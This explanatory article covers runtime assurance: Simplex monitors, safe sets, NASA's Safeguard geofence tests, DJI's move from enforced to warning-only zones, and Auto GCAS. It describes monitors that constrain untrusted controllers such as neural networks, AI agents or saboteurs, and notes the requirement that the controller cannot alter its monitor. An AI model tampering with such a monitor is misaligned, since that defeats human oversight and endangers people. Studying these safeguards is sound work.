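# Runtime monitors that keep autonomous agents out of forbidden regions

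## How a runtime monitor bounds an untrusted controller

Runtime assurance is a method in control engineering for keeping a system safe when nobody has verified its controller. This unverified controller, called the primary controller, can be a neural network, a human pilot or an AI agent. A monitor checks its commands while the system operates and passes harmless ones through unchanged. When a command would lead into a forbidden region, such as the ground below an aircraft or the space a person occupies next to a robot arm, the monitor overrides it, often by handing control to a backup controller, which is a simple manoeuvre or program that engineers trust.

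Engineers in several fields have invented this arrangement independently. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a long tutorial, lists emergency braking, sandboxing, active safety and conflict resolution among the names for it. The arrangement is attractive because, according to the tutorial, a properly built mechanism guarantees safety for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller", so the controller can even be a neural network. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the mathematics does not establish whether a real system meets them.

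### Why not verify the controller itself

The alternative is to prove the controller safe before running it, which engineers can often do for simple control software but mostly cannot do for learned controllers. A verification tool for neural networks takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input or find one that violates it. A typical query asks whether an image classifier keeps its answer when the image changes by at most a small amount. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the annual contest between such tools, that the task "remains an open problem". The tools run under a time limit, and a query that times out gives no result either way.

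Even a finished proof covers only the network's outputs, but a collision also depends on the sensors, the motors and the floor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned pipelines as still out of reach. A controller that keeps learning is even harder to verify. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody knows a learner's behaviour in advance, so nobody can verify it upfront even if it happens to be safe. Testing can't replace verification, because the failures that matter can be too rare to observe. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of flying.

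Runtime assurance reduces what engineers must verify to the monitor and, usually, the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that this work does not grow as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after each update. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller supplies the capability but keeps its authority only while the safety conditions hold.

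To illustrate the principle, Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been verified. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short routine checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program is late, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, and the sorting always finishes within a known time, whatever the fast program does.

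A monitor can check whether a steering command would leave the machine in a state that is still recoverable. There is often no quick way to check that the command is correct, as there is with the output of a sorting program.

### The control loop

The control cycle repeats many times a second. In each cycle, sensors and software estimate the system's state, x, which for a vehicle includes at least its position and velocity. The primary controller reads the estimate and proposes a command, u. The monitor then uses a model of the machine, x⁺ = F(x, u), to compute the state x⁺ that the command would produce one step later. If the backup controller could still keep the system out of the forbidden region starting from x⁺, the monitor sends the proposed command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

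The look-ahead is essential. Könighofer and colleagues observe that much of the older work on runtime enforcement corrects a program only when its record of actions would start to break the rule. That may be enough for a program that writes to a file, but a vehicle has momentum, and by then there may be no available command that can prevent the violation.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of this loop is the Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches control from the primary controller to the backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the early 1990s. Its original purpose, described by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, was to let factories and armed forces replace software in running systems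 without fear. The paper describes a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality with a minor software change. Management never installed the change because the technician who wrote the old code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process.

The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha and colleagues objected that identical copies share the same design errors, and that voting creates what they called the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, while upgrading a majority allows a bug to bring the system down. They proposed letting the versions differ and judging a new controller by its effect on the plant instead of by whether its output matched the others'. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that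 involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A simple "safety unit" would take over before a new controller's errors led to a mishap.

Much of the design was meant to protect the safety unit from the new software. Each group of programs ran in its own memory. Where a safety unit was present, new programs could reach the rest of the system only through it. It could also have priority on the processor, so that a program stuck in a loop would not keep it from running. For demonstrations, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, including any bugs they liked. The team reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

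Sha later broadened the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller could stabilise.

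Neural networks have renewed interest in the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural controllers for a pendulum and a small rover. The network runs under Linux, which they treat as untrustworthy. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides the chip's hardware into two compartments, keeps the monitor, the backup controller, the sensors and the motor outputs in a separate compartment from the network. If the network crashes, responds late or is compromised by an attacker, the other compartment still controls the motors.

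### Constraint set, safe set and forward invariance

The monitor's test rests on a distinction between two sets of states. The constraint set C contains every state outside the forbidden region. Engineers usually write each requirement i as a function φᵢ that is zero or positive when the system meets it:

C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

In an example from the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft must never come within 30 metres of each other, and φ is the distance between them minus 30 metres.

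Being in C is not yet being safe. A wingman 31 metres from the lead aircraft and closing fast has broken no rule, but may have no turn, climb or descent left that avoids breaking it a moment later. The safe set S leaves such states out:

S = {x ∈ C : some available control keeps x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0}

The word "available" matters because the limits of engines, brakes and rudders separate S from C. The distinction would be unnecessary for a machine that could stop instantly.

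The third notion is forward invariance. A set A is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in A never leaves it:

x(0) ∈ A ⇒ x(t) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0

Forward invariance is a property of the machine and its controller together, so the same set can be forward invariant under one controller and not under another. Nagumo's theorem reduces the task to checking the edge of the set, since checking every possible trajectory would be infeasible. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for controlled systems. It describes the set by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. If h has a non-zero gradient at every point of the edge, some control can hold the system in the set exactly when, at each of those points, some available command keeps h from falling.

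Engineers rarely know S exactly for complicated machines, so they certify a smaller set inside it that is forward invariant under their backup controller. If the system starts in the certified set, it stays there. In each cycle, the monitor lets the proposed command through only if it leads to another state in the set. Otherwise the backup controller acts, which keeps the system in the set. The guarantee doesn't depend on the primary controller's behavior, so it holds even if that controller is a novice pilot, a badly trained network or a saboteur.

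### A robot and a wall

Take a robot that drives straight towards a wall at v = 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it at a = 5 m/s², and a reaction time of τ = 0.1 s passes before they bite. The robot covers vτ = 1 m during the delay and then needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 m to stop. The monitor must therefore act while the wall is at least 11 m away. For any distance d and forward speed v, the condition is

h(d, v) = d − vτ − v²/2a ≥ 0

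and h has a plain physical meaning: it is the gap that remains between robot and wall once the robot has stopped. Leave out the delay for a moment and Nagumo's condition is easy to check. Under full braking d shrinks at the rate v, the braking distance v²/2a shrinks at exactly the same rate, and so h stays constant. A robot on the edge of the safe set that brakes fully stays on the edge, and comes to rest just touching the wall.

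At 10.5 m from the wall, the robot is still well inside the constraint set but is certain to crash. It has 9.5 m left when the brakes engage and hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. A monitor that compared only the robot's position with the wall's would not detect a problem until the impact.

The 11 m figure also depends on the robot holding its speed during the delay, but an untrusted controller might be accelerating. If it can add 5 m/s² for that tenth of a second, the robot travels 1.03 m, reaches 10.5 m/s and then needs 11.03 m to stop, so the monitor has to act about 12.05 m from the wall. A guarantee that holds for every primary controller has to allow for the worst command the robot could carry out before the backup takes effect.

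### Switching, filtering and finding the safe set

A Simplex monitor on this robot does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes with full force. This leaves the primary controller as much freedom as the backup allows, but the braking can be rough. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the robot is back inside the boundary and still commands acceleration, it will trigger the brakes again, and control may alternate rapidly between the primary and the backup. This switching, called chatter, wears out actuators and annoys passengers. One remedy is to latch the backup, so that it keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition.

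A safety filter instead modifies the unsafe command. In each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the system in the safe set, commonly using a control barrier function, a function of the state much like h above. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on a vehicle that tried to accelerate into an obstacle, with ten control updates a second. The switching monitors went abruptly from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the filters eased off gradually and kept slightly more distance. Filters need more computation, though, and may not always act smoothly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a drawback of safety filters.

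Filters suit systems where the monitor should interfere only slightly. The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, runs whatever control code outside users upload over the internet. Checking each program beforehand would be too much work for the staff, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

Both kinds of monitor must test whether a state is in the safe set, and they can do this in two ways. One is to evaluate a formula for the set's boundary that engineers worked out beforehand, such as the robot's h. For machines with many state variables, such a formula is hard to find, and the formulas engineers do find often cover only a small part of the true safe set. The other way is to simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. The monitor starts from the state that the proposed command would produce and computes the path the machine would follow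 under the backup controller for T seconds. It allows the command if the whole path stays in the constraint set and ends in a condition the machine can maintain indefinitely. For a ground robot, this is a standstill. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, designers use a holding circle.

Simulation handles change well, since moving a wall only changes a number in the model. But forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast. A computer also checks the path only at separate points. At 10 m/s, with a point every 0.1 s, these are up to a metre apart, so a thin post could lie undetected between two of them. Designers can close such gaps by tightening the requirement.

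The monitor treats a state as safe only if the backup controller could keep the system safe from there, so the result depends on how good the backup is. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, treats this as a structural limitation, because the monitor does not check whether the primary controller would itself have carried on safely. If the robot's backup controller braked at only 2.5 m/s², the monitor would have to intervene 21 m from the wall, and the primary controller would lose ten metres of floor that it could have used with better brakes.

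### Misses and false blocks

A monitor can err by letting a violation through (a miss) or by stopping a permissible action (a false block). Suppose the robot's brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², depending on the floor. A monitor that assumes 5 m/s² acts at 11 m, which is too late to prevent a violation on a slippery floor. Assuming 4 m/s² avoids that miss, but the monitor then acts at 13.5 m and, on a dry floor, stops the robot up to 2.5 m earlier than necessary.

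A hard guarantee fixes this trade-off in advance by allowing no misses under the stated assumptions, so every uncertainty leads to more false blocks. How many false blocks people will tolerate depends on the task. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should never close on a person but may occasionally reopen for no reason, because people can take the stairs instead. In other systems a needless intervention is itself costly or dangerous, and people lose confidence in a device that often interrupts them.

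### What the guarantee requires

The monitor is itself safety-critical, so Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Designers usually keep the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify completely, since a second monitor would itself need checking. The tutorial also advises against runtime assurance where a simple controller would suffice or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and a larger attack surface. Where a monitor is worth having, its guarantee depends on six conditions.

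1. **A region that can be defined.** Someone has to turn the prohibition into a test on the state. "Do not touch the wall" converts easily. "Select a safe landing site", an example from Zheng and colleagues, has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context and the exceptions.

2. **A correct state estimate.** The estimate must be right, or its error must have a known bound that the monitor allows for. If the robot's sensor reads 11 m when the true distance is 10 m, the monitor acts on schedule and the robot hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

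3. **A valid model.** The model may be crude as long as reality stays within the margins it allows. If the monitor assumes braking at 5 m/s² and the floor permits 4, the robot hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was designed for and those it meets, can break this condition and the previous one.

4. **A backup that works from every permitted state.** It also has to avoid causing some other harm. A manoeuvre that saves an aircraft from the ground may carry it across a boundary it was not allowed to cross.

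5. **Enough time.** The monitor must reach its verdict, and the backup must take effect, before the last recoverable moment passes. As Könighofer and colleagues remark, a monitor cannot halt the world while it computes.

6. **A monitor the primary controller cannot alter.** The same goes for the backup controller and for the path to the motors. Sha makes such protection the first property to verify in any system of this kind, and it was the reason Nesti and colleagues put their neural network in a separate compartment with no direct access to the motors.

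## NASA's Safeguard and other drone geofences

A geofence is a geographical boundary that a vehicle must stay inside or outside. For a small drone, it is usually a polygon on the map with a minimum and a maximum altitude. Enforcing this simple boundary is harder than defining it. On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and flew into the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues give this incident as an example of the hazard.

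Many commercial drones come with a geofence, but it typically runs inside the autopilot and shares its processor and satellite receiver. A fault that disables the autopilot can therefore disable the fence too. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard to avoid this. It is a small box mounted on the drone that tracks the drone's position and can end the flight without going through the autopilot.

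### A separate box with its own power

Dill, Young and Hayhurst presented the design in *SAFEGUARD* (2016). The box has its own power supply and positioning equipment, and needs no input from the rest of the drone during flight. Before take-off, the operator loads the polygons and a few numbers that describe the drone's aerodynamics. Optical isolators on the outputs stop signals from travelling back into the box.

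Two of Safeguard's outputs matter for safety. A warning line usually runs to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone around. A terminate line runs to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for instance by cutting power to the motors. Both lines start in a "violation" state and change to "compliant" only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits, so the drone stays on the ground if the operator forgets to set up Safeguard.

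Safeguard is a Simplex architecture with the autopilot as the primary controller, but its backup is unusual because it can amount to a deliberate crash. Dill and colleagues justify this by asserting that losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a catastrophe, because nobody is on board, and that the safety standards for the rest of the drone's equipment can be much simpler if it stays over places where it can do little damage. Certifying one small device should then cost less than certifying every cheap autopilot on the market.

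A crash also has a technical advantage as a backup, because a multirotor falls when it loses power, even if its control software has failed. A sailplane or flying wing could glide a long way with its motor off, so the designers suggest forcing the ailerons and rudder to extreme positions to bring it down quickly. Safeguard would then need a way to move those surfaces without relying on the autopilot or its wiring.

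### Three boundaries

Safeguard draws three boundaries for every region. The hard boundary is the polygon that the operator loaded, and the drone must never cross it. The terminate boundary lies on the permitted side of it, at a distance ε, which is the farthest the drone could travel once termination begins. The warning boundary lies farther back still, at a distance ρε, where ρ is a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses. If d is the drone's distance from the hard boundary, the logic is:

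- d > ρε: no action
- ε < d ≤ ρε: warn the autopilot
- d ≤ ε: end the flight

The safe set is the region where d exceeds ε. A drone that loses power there comes down before it reaches the hard boundary, but only if ε is an upper limit on how far the drone can travel after losing power. Safeguard recalculates ε throughout the flight from the drone's position, velocity and attitude, so the two inner boundaries move. They are close to the hard boundary when the drone is slow and move farther from it when the drone speeds up.

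The factor ρ sets how much room the autopilot gets to save the aircraft. With ε at 20 metres and ρ at 1.5, the warning comes 30 metres from the fence. A drone flying straight at the fence at 5 m/s then has two seconds to stop or turn before its motors shut off. A larger ρ makes needless crashes rarer, but the operator gets more warnings and has less airspace to fly in without them.

### Deciding whether a point is inside a polygon

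Geofencing depends on a computer being able to tell whether the drone is inside or outside a polygon. Safeguard uses two different tests to do this.

Ray casting draws a straight line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the polygon's edges. The drone is inside the polygon if and only if the number of crossings is odd (Gatilov, 2013, *Efficient Winding Angle Summation*). The rule fails when the line runs exactly through a corner, and rounding errors can make the result wrong when the line passes very close to one.

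The winding-number test counts how many times the polygon's perimeter goes around the drone. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues describe a version that needs no angles. It moves the origin to the drone, so the axes divide the plane into four quadrants, and then goes through the edges in order. An edge counts 0 if it begins and ends in the same quadrant, ±1 if it ends in a neighbouring quadrant, and ±2 if it ends in the opposite one. The sign is positive if the edge runs anticlockwise around the drone and negative if it runs clockwise. A total of zero means the drone is outside the polygon.

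For example, a drone might be at the centre of a square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each of the four edges leads anticlockwise into the next quadrant, so the total is 4 and the drone is inside. If the drone moves to (−5, 0), the whole square lies to its right. Two edges now stay within one quadrant and count 0. The other two cross the horizontal axis in opposite directions and cancel, so the total is 0 and the drone is outside.

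### What NASA proved and what it only tested

The NASA team wrote Safeguard's main functions as formal specifications in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks mathematical proofs. Dill and colleagues report proofs for many of the core sub-functions, including the one that determines whether a ray crosses a given edge. They did not prove the whole ray-casting method. That would probably require the Jordan curve theorem, which is notoriously laborious to prove. The theorem holds that a closed loop that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside.

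The proofs also assume infinitely precise numbers, while the drone's processor rounds. To check the code against the specification, the team gave corresponding functions the same names and compared them by eye. They then ran both on 100,000 cases, using 200 points for each of 500 polygons. Where the two disagreed about a point, the team checked that it lay very close to an edge. In an earlier test, a million random points were all classified correctly against one stay-in region and three stay-out regions.

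Moscato and colleagues, who worked on NASA's *PolyCARP*, an open-source library of polygon algorithms, used an edge from (1, 1) to (3, 2) to illustrate rounding errors. For a point almost exactly on that edge, exact arithmetic gives "outside" and the rounded program gives "inside", which hardly matters in practice. But the program can also miscount an edge that is well away from the point, if the point is almost exactly level with one of the edge's ends. These errors seem to cancel across different edges, though nobody had proved that they always do.

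Their remedy, published in 2019, was to generate a new program that returns either the correct answer or a warning that rounding might have changed the result. They verified this program down to the C code. If a geofence treats every such warning as a violation, rounding will never cause it to classify an outside position as inside, but it will occasionally block the drone unnecessarily.

### Flight tests at Langley

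*SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 progress report by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes flights with an eight-rotor drone on the Langley campus. In one series, the researchers left Safeguard unconnected to any other system and flew the drone back and forth across the edge of a rectangular region. Safeguard passed through all its states and produced no false alarms or missed detections. As intended, it gave warnings farther from the edge when the drone approached faster.

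A second series took place above a street on the campus, with no-fly zones over the buildings and road junctions. The flight plan deliberately led into one of these zones at 8 m/s, 30 metres above the ground. A warning now triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away. It bounced, tried again, and bounced twice more at lower speeds. The team then simulated an autopilot failure, so that the drone ignored the warning and kept going. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered an automatic landing, and the drone did not enter the zone.

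A controlled landing avoided damaging the test drone, but it did not test the fall on which ε depends. Testing the fall required cutting the power.

### Cutting the motors in flight

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes preparations for a competition in which small companies' drones would search a mock disaster area with Safeguard on board. The search area was 50 by 50 metres, and its nearest point was about 27 metres from the hard boundary.

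The team cut power to the motors with a pyrotechnic wire cutter, a small explosive device that severs the cable. In the first six flights, the terminate signal only lit a lamp, and in the next two it cut a dummy wire. The team then armed the system on two multirotors, a Tarot X6 and a DJI S1000.

The S1000 flew as planned. It finished its search pattern and headed for the boundary, Safeguard cut the motors, and the drone fell into a net. The Tarot's flight became an unplanned test against a real malfunction. When the operator switched the drone to automatic flight, it surged upwards, went into an emergency landing mode and drifted towards the boundary on the wind. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the boundary.

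| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Height when power was cut | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Horizontal distance during the fall | about 17.9 m | about 15 m |
| Excess over a simple ballistic fall | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

The Tarot's distance is partly an extrapolation, because the impact cut the recorders' power before they had saved the last stretch of data.

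Both drones travelled farther than a ballistic calculation predicts, because the wind pushed them and their propellers still produced some lift while slowing down. Safeguard can allow for this by assuming extra acceleration just before the power goes. For the Tarot, the team had set this to 2 m/s², and they concluded afterwards that 4 m/s² horizontally would have matched the fall. At the lower setting, the ballistic formula, which supplies the main term of ε, gives about 14.5 metres, roughly 3 metres too little on the only flight where something really went wrong. Safeguard also adds allowances for position error and for the polygon's edges, and the drone stayed inside.

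### A buffer for a 15-knot wind

The team used the two falls to work out a buffer for the competition, whose rules would cap the height at 30 metres, the speed at 5 m/s and the wind at 15 knots. The published figures are enough to repeat the calculation. Without air resistance, a drone takes

t = √(2 × 30 / 9.81) ≈ 2.47 s

to fall 30 metres, and at 5 m/s it covers 5 × 2.47 ≈ 12.4 metres in that time. For the wind, the team divided each drone's excess distance by the wind speed and scaled it to a fall from 30 metres. This gave 0.59 metres per knot for the Tarot and 0.54 for the S1000, or about 0.57 on average. A 15-knot wind therefore adds about 8.6 metres:

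ε ≈ 12.4 + 8.6 = 21 m

The team rounded the wind allowance up to 10 metres, which makes ε about 22.4 metres before any allowance for position error. The hard boundary was 27 metres from the search area, so ρ could be at most 27 / 22.4 ≈ 1.2 if the drones were to search up to the edge of the area at full speed without warnings. The competition later moved to a racetrack with a margin of about 40 metres, which would have permitted a ρ of nearly 1.8. The team made no test flights with the larger boundary.

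The wind figure comes from two falls by two drones on two days. As a check, the team fitted a separate simulation to the same falls and varied the drag by 20% and the wind by 2 knots in either direction. The longest simulated fall was 22.5 metres, which leaves practically no margin within the buffer. A fall in a stronger gust, or by a drone of an unusual shape, could exceed it.

### What the proof leaves out

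The theorems establish that a calculation returns the right answer for a given drone position and fence polygon, but they can't show that those inputs are correct, or that cutting the motors will work and do no harm.

A satellite receiver can lose its signal among buildings, pick up reflections from walls, or be jammed or spoofed with counterfeit signals. Geuther and colleagues found that position errors were several times larger with the antenna on a lower tray than on the upper deck, where it had a clear view of the sky. Safeguard's original design therefore allows for a second positioning source. For their tests, the designers chose Locata, a network of small ground transmitters that works without satellites. It covers only the area around its transmitters, and in 2016 Dill and colleagues knew of no independent system that worked worldwide.

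In the competition version, both position sources were GPS receivers. Safeguard ended the flight if either failed or if their positions diverged too far. This catches a broken receiver, but a spoofed signal can make both report the same wrong position. The rule can also make a drone crash in the middle of its permitted area because one receiver has failed.

If someone enters a corner of the polygon incorrectly, Safeguard will enforce the wrong boundary. NASA's engineers adopted the data standards for airliners' navigation databases, which require a record of every change and evidence that nothing has corrupted the data since it was created. They assumed the strictest of three assurance levels. These procedures make errors rarer, but they help less when a no-fly zone takes effect after the operator has loaded the map.

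The termination mechanism uses a wire cutter that fires only if somebody has armed it and it receives an electric current. The interface box has one switch to arm the cutter and another to divert the current to a test lamp, so if either is in the wrong position, the fence has no backup. The box has indicator lights to guard against this.

Both drones were falling at about 16 or 17 m/s (around 60 km/h) near the end, so Safeguard's termination of their flights would have put someone underneath in far more danger than a drone straying a few metres over the line. Termination is acceptable only if the permitted area is empty, which Safeguard does not check. Over populated areas, Dill and colleagues suggest stopping the motors and releasing a parachute. But a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind for longer, so ε must be larger.

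### DJI gives the decision back to the pilot

Safeguard is meant for operators who want a geofence or need one for permission to fly. The Chinese manufacturer DJI built the geofences that most drone owners have encountered, and it decided for its customers where they could fly.

DJI introduced its system, called GEO, in 2013. After one of its drones crashed in the White House compound in January 2015, the company announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington, as Kedmey (2015) reported. The update would also geofence zones around more than 10,000 airports. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas and, according to Fortune (2015), would not enter them.

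On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. They became "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where the app warns the pilot but no longer stops the drone. In Safeguard's terms, DJI kept the warning boundary and removed the terminate boundary behind it. The company had been making the same change in Europe since January 2024 (DJI, 2025).

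In a follow-up article, DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had required geofencing in more than ten years. They had preferred measures such as Remote ID, in which a drone broadcasts the equivalent of a number plate. The old fence also blocked legitimate flights. A pilot with instant FAA approval to fly near an airport could still have to wait for DJI staff to review an unlocking request by hand, which could delay emergency services. DJI's zones also did not always match the FAA's. False blocks and wrong boundary data are both drawbacks of an enforced fence.

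DJI's claim that GEO had "always been an educational" tool is less convincing, because GEO could prevent a drone from flying until DJI issued a licence. The company also wrote that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected publicly. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* (2025) quotes him as writing of "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace rules. The article adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, which weakens DJI's argument that the authorities can trace offenders instead.

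It also mentions a collision the week before, in which a DJI drone of this size damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service. The collision shows the risk, but it happened before DJI removed the geofence in the United States, so the removal can't have caused it. If anything, the old system failed to prevent it.

DJI has not reversed the decision. DroneDJ (November 2025) described it as part of a long-planned effort to give pilots the same tools in every region, and reported that DJI denied it was a protest against the US government. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has since banned foreign-made drones and expects the ban to strengthen American manufacturers, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that the agency has also proposed removing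 previously approved DJI models from sale. Neither measure restores the geofence on drones that people already own.

### Rules for fences that have to hold

European law does not require ordinary consumer drones to have an enforced fence either. Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, drones in classes C1 to C3, which can weigh up to 25 kilograms, need a "geo-awareness" function. It must let the pilot load data on airspace limits and must warn of a likely breach, but it does not have to stop the drone.

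The standards body ASTM International publishes a practice, F3269, for aircraft whose safety depends on a monitor. Its 2021 edition, F3269-21, covers runtime assurance in general, with geofencing as one application. It describes a form of the Simplex architecture and requires developers to build the monitor, the switch and the backup to a higher standard than the function these parts guard. Each aircraft's safety assessment, rather than the practice, sets the required reliability.

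In Europe, operators assess riskier drone flights with a method called the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). Version 2.0, which the EU's aviation safety agency adopted in 2019, requires "enhanced containment" in cases such as flights next to crowds. For these flights, the probability of leaving the planned flight volume must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may carry the drone beyond the buffer around that volume. Version 2.5, published in 2024, grades containment as low, medium or high.

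Flight tests alone could hardly demonstrate such a rate. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 flight hours without an escape, and the competition team's 48 flights with Safeguard totaled four hours. Engineers could instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of each part. Safeguard's designers could not yet do that in 2016, because several of the prototype's components were off-the-shelf products with no reliability estimates.

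## Automatic protections on crewed aircraft: Auto GCAS and Qantas Flight 72

Safeguard can end a flight by letting the drone fall, because nobody is on board. On a crewed aircraft, the backup must keep the aircraft flying, and a needless activation can hurt the people inside. Two systems in service override human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls fighter jets out of dives, and its manufacturer credits it with saving 13 pilots. The Airbus A330's flight computers lower the nose when the aircraft is close to a stall. On Qantas Flight 72, in October 2008, they lowered it during normal cruise because of false data, and the manoeuvre injured at least 119 people.

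### Pulling out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. In a fighter, the pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS to prevent these crashes, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014.

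The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, a stored map of ground heights. According to AFRL, the software scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the map. If a crash looks likely, it first prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it waits until the last moment, rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. Then it returns control to the pilot. It must roll first because lift acts at right angles to the wings. Pulling back on the stick in a steep bank mostly turns the aircraft, and pulling back upside down steepens the dive.

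Auto GCAS is a Simplex architecture with the pilot as the primary controller and a roll-and-pull manoeuvre as the backup. When the backup activates, it fully replaces the pilot's commands instead of blending with them.

How late the recovery can start depends mainly on speed and dive angle. In a simplified model, an aircraft dives at constant speed V, at an angle γ below the horizon, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

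Δh = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 250 m/s (about 490 knots), a 5-g pull-up from a 60-degree dive takes about 750 metres. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft descends another 217 metres in that time. The recovery must therefore begin at least 967 metres above flat ground.

### Intervening late or early

The aircraft is descending at 217 metres a second, so if the recovery starts half a second late, the lowest point of its path is more than 100 metres underground. Starting two seconds early, at 1,400 metres, is safe, but it takes control away from a pilot who meant to dive to 1,100 metres and pull out there.

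Early intervention allows a gentler manoeuvre. A 3-g pull-up loses about 1,420 metres of altitude, nearly twice as much as one at 5 g, so a system limited to 3 g would have to act far sooner and would interrupt many more intentional dives. Late intervention avoids those interruptions but leaves little margin for error. If the aircraft achieves only 4 g instead of the expected 5, it needs another 230 metres. An error in the terrain map or the measured altitude reduces the margin by the same amount.

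Auto GCAS intervenes late because of the order of its requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, lists by priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, practise air combat and fly in close formation. The system may act only when a collision would otherwise follow.
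3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions ranks last among Auto GCAS's design priorities, even though it is the system's purpose. Fighter pilots spend much of a training flight flying close to the ground or toward it, so a cautious system would constantly interrupt them. Pilots who expect needless interruptions have a reason to use the system's override, which would stop it from preventing collisions.

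Ranking the requirements in this order means accepting that the system won't prevent every crash. If a dive begins so low that only a pull-up beyond the aircraft's limits would clear the ground, the first requirement forbids that pull-up. If the map or the position is slightly wrong, the system may respond too late, because the second requirement makes it wait as long as it can. A hard guarantee would require acting earlier. Auto GCAS gives up part of that guarantee so that pilots can do their work and will leave the system switched on.

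### The rescue of May 2016

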